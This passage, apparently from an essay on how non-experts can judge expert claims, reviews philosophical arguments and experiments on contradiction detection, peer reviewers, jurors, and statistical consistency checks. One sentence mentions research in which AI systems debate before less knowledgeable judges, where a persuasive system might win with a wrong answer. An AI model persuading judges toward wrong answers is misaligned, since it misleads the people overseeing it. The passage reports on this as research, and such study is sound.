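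Agreement among experts is harder for a novice to use than it looks. People who reject mainstream climate science often accept that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute the agreement to groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to defer to one another, which varies from field to field. Credentials pose a similar problem, because both sides of a lasting dispute can usually produce impressive ones. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the "merchants of doubt", people who knowingly promoted a false account of the science.

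Levy does not deny that people use Goldman's criteria, or that they can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and scientific journals will trust the researchers those institutions endorse. A climate sceptic who trusts different institutions will trust the researchers that those endorse, and would not reach a better answer by checking credentials more carefully. So the criteria are least useful to people who don't know whom to trust, or who already trust the wrong side.

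Levy's examples are mostly long-running public disputes. These are unusually hard cases because, as he says, disputes tend not to persist when outsiders can easily check who is right. A criterion that fails in the climate debate may still help someone compare two mechanics, as he partly accepts. He also grants that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever both experts accept.

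Levy's argument has less force against coherence checks, because arithmetic and logic do not belong to any one field. A reader can point out that two totals differ without trespassing, but starts to trespass when deciding how much the mismatch matters or what it shows about the writer's competence.

### The case for trusting lay judgment

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more hopeful. She argued that a policy can be democratically legitimate even if voters cannot assess the research behind it, provided that they can reliably tell which scientists are trustworthy and what those scientists agree on. She proposed criteria for judging this, applied them to global warming, and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily use them.

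Several of her criteria concern qualifications. According to Levy, she ranks active researchers first, then people who only have a doctorate, then people with only a first degree. Like Goldman, she also favours experts who can answer their rivals' arguments. Other criteria concern honesty. As Grundmann summarises them, laypeople should be wary of scientists who have used fraudulent methods, misrepresent their opponents, select only favourable evidence or avoid peer review. A patient reader can sometimes detect misrepresentation by comparing a scientist's account of an opponent's paper with the paper itself. Selective use of evidence is much harder for an outsider to spot, because it involves leaving things out.

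Anderson acknowledged that surveys showed a gap between the scientific consensus on global warming and public opinion, which needs explaining if her criteria are so easy to use. According to Levy, she thinks the main problem is whether people are disposed to use the criteria, and she recommends more dialogue across partisan divides. Levy thinks people on both sides already use them but start from different institutions. The surveys are consistent with either explanation.

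In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that nearly everyone learns whom to believe by living in a society, and can apply this skill, which they call "ubiquitous discrimination", to scientists as they do to politicians and salespeople. A citizen who cannot follow a technical argument may still notice that a speaker dodges questions or has something to sell. Levy replies that if ordinary social skill counts as expertise, then a layperson who uses it to settle a scientific dispute is an expert trespassing on another field. The skill is most useful for social questions, such as who is paying a witness. It is less useful for judging a well-coached witness, who has practised making a good impression, so Brewer's objection is strongest here.

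*Evaluating Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, lawyers and legal scholars, offers non-scientists a five-part method for examining the evidence itself, based on principles common to all sciences. The method includes asking how well a theory explains the data and which data support or undermine it. An expert who has no data will fail this test in front of any judge, but a judge may need knowledge of the field to tell whether an expert's data are any good.

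### Recognising a rebuttal without understanding it

Goldman and Levy both accept that novices cannot assess most esoteric premises directly. They also have little reason to disagree about rebuttals that expose a contradiction or a wrong sum, because a novice can check such errors once someone points them out. They disagree about whether a novice can recognise a successful rebuttal without understanding it. Suppose a pharmacist objects that 400 mg of a painkiller is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the company replies that the body breaks the drug down into inactive substances. This would answer the objection for some drugs but be irrelevant for others. A patient cannot tell whether it answers the objection for this drug, and the reply sounds equally good either way.

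A missing rebuttal is easier to recognise. In Goldman's example, expert B has no answer to expert A's evidence, and a novice may be able to see that without knowing the field. But anyone who has prepared for a debate will have something to say. If the test exposes only people who have no reply, it catches much the same obvious quacks that Hardwig already thought a layperson could spot.

Goldman does not need novices to be right about every rebuttal. He needs genuine experts to look like the winners more often than their rivals do. Some invented numbers show when this would hold. Suppose each debate has one genuine expert and one pretender. In ordinary debates, novices think that the genuine expert won 80% of the time, but when the pretender is a skilled professional debater, this falls to 20%. If h is the share of debates that involve a professional, the chance that the apparent winner is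 the genuine expert is

0.8(1 − h) + 0.2h = 0.8 − 0.6h.

If professionals appear in 10% of debates, a novice who always trusts the apparent winner will be right 74% of the time. At 50%, this strategy is no better than tossing a coin, and above 50%, the novice would do better to trust the apparent loser.

Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are skilled debaters too. If that were true, novices could identify the expert by picking the loser, but only if they knew which debates involved such a mismatch, and usually they don't. Evidence about interests can help, because a novice who learns that one side has hired a professional debater has reason to give the performance less weight.

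Goldman gives a reason to expect genuine experts to do better in ordinary debates, while Grundmann and Levy give reasons to expect skilled pretenders to beat them. Philosophical argument can't establish how often novices pick the right side, or how much this depends on the subject, the time available and the speakers' preparation, and none of the three measured it. Measuring it requires experiments on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Researchers have used mock juries to study how lay people judge expert testimony. They have also tested the idea behind dialectical superiority by having AI systems debate in front of less knowledgeable judges, where a persuasive system might win with a wrong answer.

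## Experiments on readers, peer reviewers and jurors

A contradiction helps lay judges only if they notice it. The earlier calculation of how much evidence a pass provides assumed that a judge catches 60% of the errors that make a report incoherent, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured how many errors people catch by giving them texts with known errors and counting the ones they report.

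### Contradictions in short texts and long tables

Children often accept texts that contradict themselves. In a 1979 study, the psychologist Ellen Markman gave short essays to schoolchildren aged roughly eight to twelve and asked them to help her judge whether the essays were easy to understand. One essay said that fish need light to see, that the bottom of the ocean is completely dark, and that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Many of the twelve-year-olds thought essays like this made sense.

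Markman had tested omissions two years earlier, by giving younger children card-game instructions that left out something they needed to know. The youngest often noticed the omission only when they tried to play. Acting on advice can reveal what is missing from it, but this would be a dangerous way for a patient to discover the missing liver test in the drug report.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), José Otero and Walter Kintsch found that secondary-school students also missed contradictions in short passages about science. One passage said that superconductivity had only been achieved by cooling materials to very low temperatures, and a few lines later that it had been achieved by heating them considerably. Students who missed a contradiction tended to leave one of the two statements out when they recalled the passage, or to change it to fit the other. Otero and Kintsch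 suggested that some readers give too much weight to what they have already accepted, which suppresses whatever conflicts with it. If that is right, these readers remember only one statement and never compare the two, so asking them afterwards whether the text was consistent is a poor test.

Adults with scientific training do badly at finding contradictions in tables of numbers. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested 260 people on a real journal article about stem cell treatment for chronic heart failure. Half were medical students, and most of the others were doctors or researchers. Participants had to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies, defined as two or more statements or results that cannot both be true.

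The article contained 39 discrepancies. It reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a lesion in a particular artery, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group. A measure of oxygen consumption went from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Patients listed as dead or out of contact in one part of the article were listed elsewhere as attending later examinations. A reader can find any of these without knowing cardiology. Cole and colleagues left out of the count a graph that could not have come from the software named in the article, because spotting that problem took specialist knowledge.

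The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart failure that runs from one to four. The scoring was generous, since anyone who pointed out several errors of one type in a table got credit for all the errors of that type. Readers who spent longer on the article or had experience of publishing research did slightly better, but even published authors who spent at least the median time on it found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

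In the earlier example, checking for coherence is nearly useless if the judge catches 4.7% of the visible errors instead of 60%. A report that passes has a 29.5% chance of containing an error, compared with 30% before anyone read it. That estimate is too pessimistic for an article like this one, with 39 discrepancies, because a reader has to find only one to become suspicious, and 38% of the readers found at least one.

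Inattention explains part of the result. When Cole and colleagues asked readers afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had compared the two groups of patients or looked for the study's conclusions. Only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies. The problem readers noticed most often, at 18%, was that the two groups differed significantly at the start in how well their hearts pumped. Doctors learn to look for such differences when they read a trial, but few people in any profession routinely check whether a reported percentage, such as 18.1% of 200, gives a whole number.

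Readers could use the discrepancies once somebody had pointed them out. After seeing a marked-up copy, 49% of those who answered a question about the article's conclusion thought it was wrong, and 22% thought it was right. This is the paper's main practical argument for telling readers about discrepancies. After earlier complaints from critics, the journal had re-examined the article, cleared it and declined to do so. That would be a reasonable policy if readers could find the problems alone.

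Groups should do much better than individuals, provided their members compare notes. Together, the 260 readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed in their own long analysis. If twelve people, the size of many juries, read the article separately and each has a 38% chance of finding at least one discrepancy, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is over 99%. The chance that someone finds a particular discrepancy is much lower. It would be 44% if each reader had a 4.7% chance of spotting it, and the average across all 39 discrepancies must be lower still because some were far harder to spot than others.

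### The Moses illusion

People also miss errors that they have the knowledge to correct. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Unlike the contradictions above, the error conflicts with something the reader remembers rather than with another part of the text, so the illusion tests correspondence. It gives some idea of how reliably a pharmacist would catch the kidney dose, since the pharmacist also has to recall a fact at the right moment.

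Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981, as Speckmann and Unkelbach recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. People who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them. The error rate fell to 26.5% when the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name. When they replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

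The usual explanation is that people check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember. They often miss the error in a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark because Moses, like Noah, is a male leader from the Old Testament. They notice it if the name is Nixon. Errors in expert work can be hard for reviewers to catch for the same reason, since a competent writer's errors usually resemble the truth. A pharmacist would probably notice a dose of 400 grams more easily than a dose of 400 milligrams that should have been 200.

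Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but politely ignore it. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included the option "can't say", which the instructions explained was the correct choice for questions that could not be answered. The students still fell for 49% of the distorted questions and chose "can't say" for only 39%. Later experiments in the same paper paid people for correct answers and charged them for wrong ones, which reduced the illusion only slightly.

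The students also chose "can't say" for 11% of the normal questions. A person reading for errors raises false alarms, which an arithmetic check can avoid. Suppose that one statement in ten in a report is distorted. At the students' rates, a reader of 100 statements would flag about four of the ten distorted ones and about ten of the 90 normal ones, so fewer than a third of the flags would be correct. The real false alarm rate may be lower, because some students may have confused "can't say" with the option "don't know".

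Lack of knowledge explains little of the Moses illusion. In one experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach checked whether people knew the facts behind the questions. Excluding the cases where they didn't lowered the rate of wrong answers only from 54% to 52%, according to Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*.

Beucler and colleagues ran three experiments on whether avoiding the illusion takes careful thought. In the basic design, participants answered each question under time pressure while a second task occupied their attention, then answered it again without a time limit. Some people spotted the wrong word straight away. Those who missed it were less confident in their answers than they were on normal questions, even when they had to hurry. Readers who feel slightly uneasy about a sentence may therefore have noticed a real problem, and may want to check it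 again.

Well-written text can make the problem worse. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research that found people fall for the illusion less often when the question is harder to read. If the same is true of AI-written proofs, the polish that Terence Tao described also makes readers less likely to notice a mistake.

Experts catch more errors in their own field, but they may still miss errors they have the knowledge to recognise. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students of biology and history questions about both subjects and asked them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat the errors later. They still missed some when the researchers bolded and underlined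 the wrong words, so they had probably not just skipped over those words.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

The best-known test of how many errors experts catch is *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), conducted at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper. They chose trials about medical records and communication so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could assess them. They sent the papers one at a time to 607 of the journal's reviewers and trained some of them after the first paper.

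In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the paper they saw before any training, and 2.71 (30%) and 3.0 (33%) in the two later papers. This modest rise may not mean that reviewers improved, because those who dropped out had found fewer errors at the start (2.11, against 2.67 for those who stayed).

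The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, in which something other than chance influences which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors related to a study's context.

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found about 30% of the planted faults of method, while the 260 readers of the heart failure article found about 5% of its discrepancies. This suggests that contradictions in a paper's own numbers are harder to catch than faults of method, even though seeing them takes no training. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. For example, half of the readers were students, and 39 discrepancies in dense tables take longer to find than nine errors. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with what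 readers noticed in the heart failure article. People with training look for the flaws that their training covers, and it seldom covers checking other people's arithmetic.

Training had a small effect. One group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received the same material to study at home, and a control group received no training. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards.

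| | No training | Workshop | Study at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| About six months after that | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The trained reviewers found up to one extra error in the first of these tests. In the later test, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the reviewers' scores before training. About four in five trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which summarises a 2023 review of the research, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7. These figures almost certainly come from the same *BMJ* study, so they don't independently confirm its result. They are from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review,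 gives 418 as the smallest number who reviewed any of the *BMJ* papers.

Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. In the later test, 91% of the reviewers who had studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. This was an improvement, since all three papers deserved rejection. But the reviewers never saw a version without planted errors, so it is unclear from the trial whether training made them better at recognising bad papers or just harsher towards all papers.

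Counting reported errors probably underestimates how many the reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, has described a different test in which 300 reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors and none found more than five. One of the 300 replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, saying they had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted further comments. This review would have scored three out of eight, even though it was a sensible response to a hopeless paper.

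But stopping early cannot explain all the missed errors. In the 2004 report, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who later dropped out did not recommend rejecting the paper they saw before training. These reviewers had not stopped because they had found enough to reject it, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who did recommend rejection.

Other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the rates. Reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some of them careless and others unusually careful. A few searched for the papers and found the published originals, then either assumed that the work was good or guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Schroter and colleagues argue that these influences should have affected all three groups about equally. If so, the comparison between trained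 and untrained reviewers is still sound, but the figure of roughly 30% could be too high or too low.

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know exactly what a reviewer has missed, but the errors they choose may be unrealistic. Reviewers for the *BMJ* do not normally see papers with nine major faults, and a paper that bad invites suspicion. If an otherwise careful paper contained one mistake, the rest of the paper would not raise that suspicion. The heart failure article partly answers this objection because its discrepancies were not planted, although it had even more of them.

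The errors reviewers find also depend on the paper's conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, gave its identical methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it for publication. So experts check a conclusion less strictly when it is one they hope to see, and there is little reason to expect patients to be stricter with advice they welcome.

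### Jurors and judges

Jurors have to judge how much research proves from an expert's description of it more often than they have to find a contradiction in a table. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez tested how well people do this in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009). They asked 248 people eligible for jury service to read about a simulated child sexual abuse case, in which a defence expert described a study he had carried out on witnesses' memory.

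In one version of the case, the study was sound. Each of the other versions contained a single flaw:

- The study had no control group, so there was nothing to compare its results with.
- The study had a confound, meaning that the groups differed in some further way that could explain the result.
- The researcher's expectations could have influenced the result.

Participants rated the sound study higher in quality than the one without a control group, but not higher than the other two flawed studies. The flaws also made no difference to how credible participants found the child or to what they thought of the police interview.

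None of these flaws is specific to psychology, so a juror who understood experiments in general could have recognised all three. But a coherence check would not have found them, because an expert can describe a badly designed study without contradicting himself. Jurors may have done better with the missing control group because people routinely ask what a result is being compared with. To spot a confound, they had to think of another explanation for the result themselves.

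American courts expect the opposing side to expose weak science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court set out how federal judges should screen scientific evidence, and it named cross-examination and contrary evidence among the ways to challenge weak testimony that a judge has let in. Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether contrary evidence works in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Their mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the research behind the defence expert's testimony was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods.

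Jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert became more sceptical of expert testimony in general and returned more guilty verdicts, whatever the quality of the defence's research. If the rebuttal had helped them judge the science, it would have hurt the defence more when its research was flawed. An opposing expert who addressed the methods helped jurors no more than one who didn't.

Goldman hopes that a novice can recognise the better expert by watching two experts argue. A single exchange in a written transcript is a much weaker signal than the one-sided debate he had in mind. Still, his advice works only if novices react differently to good and bad rebuttals, or at least if good experts produce most of the rebuttals. Levett and Kovera's jurors reacted to the fact that someone had disagreed, and any party that can afford an expert can get that reaction, even if the research under attack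 is sound.

Judges decide which experts a jury hears, and most judges, like most jurors, are laypeople in science. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state court judges about the criteria in *Daubert*. These include whether a test could show a theory to be false (falsifiability), how often a technique gives wrong results (its error rate), whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates.

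The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance. Those two criteria let a judge rely on what other scientists have already decided, much as Goldman's appeals to agreement and credentials do, while the first two require the judge to examine the science. The survey measured whether judges could explain the terms, which is harder than using them. A judge who cannot define falsifiability may still notice that an expert's theory would fit any result. But lawyers argue about admissibility in these terms, so a judge who does not understand them is likely to have trouble following the argument.

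### Whether one inconsistency predicts other errors

A lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction usually wants the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony. An old legal maxim expresses this idea as *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). A patient who finds two different recovery totals in the drug report might likewise distrust the dose.

The number of inconsistencies in an honest witness's account is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest of it. Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and Gregory Mitchell reviewed the evidence in a 2009 chapter on consistency and accuracy in eyewitness testimony. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged or filmed crime and describe it in two separate interviews, and researchers compare each statement with what happened. Contradictory statements are often wrong, since at least one of each pair must be, but a witness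 who changes their mind about the colour of the robber's jacket may still be right about the car.

Lawyers also attack witnesses for mentioning something in the second interview that they left out of the first. Such details are usually accurate, though less so than details given both times. A different question can jog a person's memory, and nobody reports everything they remember the first time. Adding a detail does not contradict an earlier account that left it out, so a coherence check that flagged it would not be sound.

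Fisher and colleagues' explanation is that people notice and retain the parts of an event separately, so a mistake about one part need not affect the others. This reasoning does not cover witnesses who lie. Someone willing to invent one detail may well have invented more, and the maxim's defenders probably have liars in mind.

In reports of medical trials, contradictions are associated with wider problems. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found 348 discrepancies in 50 retracted reports and 131 in 50 unretracted ones, counted by researchers who did not know which were which. The median was four for a retracted report and zero for an unretracted one. The odds of retraction were 5.7 times as high for a report with at least one discrepancy as for a report with none.

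The difference from eyewitnesses makes sense if errors in a trial report share a cause. The same team usually collects the data, analyses them and writes up the results. If they were careless with one table, they were probably careless with others, and if they made up the data, none of the results can be trusted. The link may also be partly circular, since journals may have retracted some of the reports because readers complained about the discrepancies.

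So the patient has better grounds for suspicion than the juror, because a single writer or team produced the whole drug report. But a contradiction is still weak evidence that a report deserves retraction. At least a quarter of the unretracted reports contained five or more discrepancies, and journals retract only a tiny share of what they publish, so most reports with a contradiction will never be retracted. The absence of a retraction isn't very reassuring either, because the heart failure article, which had 39 discrepancies, was not retracted when its journal examined it a second time.

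## Consistency checks on published statistics and human forecasters

Simple arithmetic would have revealed many of the discrepancies that readers missed in the heart failure article. A computer can do that arithmetic for every number in a paper, and researchers have run such checks on thousands of articles that had already passed peer review.

### Averages that cannot occur

In *The GRIM Test*, Nick Brown and James Heathers describe one of the simplest checks, which applies when people answer in whole numbers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If 20 patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, a total of 65 gives an average of 3.25, and a total of 66 gives 3.30. An average of 3.27 would need a total of 65.4, so a paper that reports it contains a mistake somewhere. The 3.47 in the drug report fails the same test. The test also covers percentages, which are averages of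 zeros and ones multiplied by 100, and the 18.1% of 200 patients in the heart failure article fails it too.

GRIM works best on small samples. An average printed to two decimal places has 100 possible decimal endings, from .00 to .99, and 20 patients can produce only 20 of them. If an error replaced the true average with a random number, GRIM would detect it about 80% of the time. With 50 patients it would detect about half of these errors, and with 100 it would detect none, because every ending is then possible. Averaging over several questions weakens the test in the same way, since 20 patients who each answer five questions give 100 answers.

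Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test only 71 of them. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, including 16 that appeared to contain several. They requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine, all of which contained at least one real reporting error. Three of the nine needed extensive corrections, which is the closest available measure from this study of how often the errors mattered.

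Nine out of nine is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the nine were typical, more than a quarter of GRIM's flags could still be false alarms. They may not be typical, since authors who suspect their numbers are wrong have a reason not to share their data. A flagged number also often has a possible innocent explanation, such as a missing answer that the paper doesn't mention.

GRIM tests only averages. A few months after Brown and Heathers released their paper, Allard recounts, Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. The arithmetic is less obvious but just as strict. Suppose the 20 scores average 3.25, so they add up to 65. Squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the squares of the scores must also add up to an odd number. A standard deviation of 1.50 is therefore impossible, because it would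 require the squares to add up to 254, but 1.48 and 1.52 are both possible. Hardly any reader would notice this, even among those who use standard deviations every day.

Finding the cause of an inconsistency takes much more work than spotting it. In 2017 Brown, Anaya and Tim van der Zee reported about 150 inconsistencies in four papers on diners at a pizza buffet, all from Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell University. Readers could not tell from the papers alone whether the cause was typing errors, missing data on diners or something worse. The arithmetic checks led to an investigation by Cornell, which had access to the laboratory and found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. The *JAMA* journals retracted six of his other papers after Cornell told them that it did not have the original records and could not vouch for the results.

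### Recalculating p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. They calculate the p-value from a test statistic, which measures how large the effect is relative to the noise in the data, and from the degrees of freedom, which depend on the size of the sample. Papers in psychology normally print all three numbers together. The program statcheck finds these numbers in a paper's text, recalculates the p-value from the other two and flags any mismatch.

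Suppose the drug report compares its two groups of 20 patients and gives a test statistic of 1.90, 38 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.03. Recalculating the p-value from the other two numbers gives 0.065. The result reported as significant is therefore not significant, and the error could reverse the report's conclusion.

Michèle Nuijten and her colleagues ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. One in eight contained a gross mismatch that may have affected the statistical conclusion. The average rate of inconsistency stayed level or fell over the period.

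*Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals* (Nuijten, 2016) reports that the errors also systematically favor significant results. Random typing mistakes should hide significant results about as often as they create them. Nuijten considers publication bias the most prominent of several possible causes. Journals prefer significant findings, so a paper is more likely to be published if an error has made a result significant than if it has hidden a significant one.

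Critics dispute how many of the results statcheck flags are real errors. In the example above, a p-value of 0.03 would be correct if the researchers had run a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. According to R-bloggers' *Statcheck*, the program tries to detect such tests by looking for phrases like "one-tailed" in the surrounding text, but imperfectly. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt raised the more serious objection that statcheck flags p-values that researchers have rightly adjusted to allow for lucky results across many tests, while passing papers that wrongly leave out the adjustment. Nuijten and her colleagues replied that such adjustments did not account for the high rate of inconsistencies they had found.

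Even a low rate of false alarms would matter for the claim that half of all papers are inconsistent, because one flag is enough to count a paper. If statcheck wrongly flagged 1% of correct p-values, a flawless paper with 15 of them would have a 14% chance of being counted. At 4.5%, the chance would be about half. The figure for gross errors has the same weakness, and the example shows that a one-sided test can be wrongly flagged as a gross error. A lay judge can therefore treat an impossible average as close to proof of a mistake in the report, but should ask the authors about a mismatched p-value.

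Nuijten proposes that journals run statcheck on manuscripts before publication. This would probably prevent many errors, but a flag does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. An author in a hurry could replace the p-value with the one statcheck calculated, even if the real mistake was in the test statistic. The paper would then pass the check with the error still in it, and readers would no longer see an inconsistency.

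### What correct arithmetic leaves untested

Both tools would pass a badly designed study that reported its numbers correctly. Suppose the company had given the painkiller to the 20 patients with the mildest back pain and the dummy pill to the other 20. The average scores would be possible and the p-values would match, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the painkiller worked. Both tools would also pass a trial in which patients' cheerfulness was measured and reported as pain relief. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were looking for faults like these, and they found about 30% of them.

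Invented data can also pass these checks, depending on how someone invents them. A person who makes up averages directly may well report an impossible one, because few people think about the totals behind them. But if they make up 40 individual patient scores in a spreadsheet and use software to calculate the averages and p-values, those results will all be correct for the invented scores. Other statistical methods can sometimes expose such data, for instance when the scores are spread too evenly, but a judge then has to know what real scores look like.

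Language models can read both a paper's argument and its numbers, so they might find contradictions that GRIM and statcheck are not designed to detect. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice contributes to human breast cancer. Three experts answered questions about each paper, and the study measured whether adding a model's answers to theirs lowered the level of agreement. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. The other two, both Gemini models, too readily accepted that a paper had met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

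The models did worst at appraising methods and at finding contradictions in the full papers. Long papers are hard for people too, which may help explain why the models struggled to find contradictions even though the researchers classed that task as needing research training but no specialist knowledge. The models dated from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The researchers could not directly compare the models' error rate on these tasks with the experts', and agreement with people is a poor measure of accuracy here. If a model misses the same contradiction as a human reader, the two count as agreeing, and if it finds one the reader missed, the finding appears to be a false alarm. This could happen often, given how many discrepancies Cole and colleagues' readers missed. To measure a tool's real rate of false alarms, someone has to check each flag against the paper. That is much easier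 than finding the contradiction, and for many contradictions a patient outsider could do it.

### Scoring experts without the answers

A lay judge who has to choose between several experts might also test the experts' consistency instead of their documents. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to do this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must be able to discriminate, which means giving different answers to different cases, and to be consistent, which means giving similar answers to similar cases. Either is easy alone, since a doctor could be perfectly consistent by telling every patient that their risk is 50%, or give plenty of different answers by picking numbers at random.

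The index divides discrimination by inconsistency. The judge shows the expert several cases, each more than once, and calculates

index = (variation between cases) / (variation between repeated answers to the same case),

where both parts are mean squares, the averages of squared differences that statisticians use in an analysis of variance. No part of the formula contains the right answer. In the invented example below, three doctors each estimate the risk of a complication for three patients, on two occasions.

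| | Patient with a true risk of 25% | Patient with a true risk of 50% | Patient with a true risk of 75% | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20, 30 | 45, 55 | 70, 80 | 25 |
| Doctor B | 35, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 65 | 4 |
| Doctor C | 70, 80 | 45, 55 | 20, 30 | 25 |

Doctor A's variation between patients is 1,250 and the variation between repeated answers is 50, so A's score is 1,250 divided by 50, or 25. Doctor B is just as consistent but separates the patients less, and scores 4. The index correctly ranks A above B. But doctor C, who puts the patients in exactly the wrong order, also scores 25 and therefore ranks above B, even though C's answers are much further from the truth.

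Few real doctors are as confused as C, but the index also misses smaller mistakes. If a doctor doubled every dose, both parts of the ratio would quadruple and the index would stay the same. Weiss and Shanteau recognised this and regarded a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, because someone can earn it while doing the task wrongly.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the index tracks skill. It separated experts from non-experts in the two studies that Weiss and Shanteau first reported. In a simulation of air traffic control, it fell when controllers had more aircraft to handle, and it kept rising with training after accident counts had stopped improving. These tests are slightly circular because the researchers had to decide who the experts were, or which tasks were harder, before they could compare the index with those judgments. Weiss and others later avoided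 this problem by testing the index on mental arithmetic and golf putting, where anyone can see how far off an answer or a putt is.

The index is hard for a patient to use because it needs many answers from the same expert, including answers to repeated questions. A human doctor may remember the first answer and repeat it out of pride.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Probabilities are quicker to check, because two or three related questions are enough to show whether someone's answers are coherent. De Finetti's theorem shows that repairing an incoherent forecast is guaranteed to improve it. The theorem does not show whether people whose forecasts were coherent from the start also know more, which has to be tested by experiment.

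Early studies found no consistent link between forecasters' coherence and their accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that those studies were too small and that the early measure of coherence let opposite errors cancel out. Someone whose probabilities added up to too much on one question and too little on the next could look coherent. They cite later evidence that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of people in a large forecasting tournament, were more coherent than other forecasters.

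Christopher Karvetski and his co-authors applied the idea in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. The participants were 58 psychology undergraduates rather than experts, and they judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, that Armstrong was not, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Two people can't both have been first, so the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was either of them.

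Suppose a student says 0.7 for Armstrong, 0.2 for Aldrin and 0.6 for either. The nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The distance d between the two sets is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.17. One common formula then gives the student a weight of

e^(−βd),

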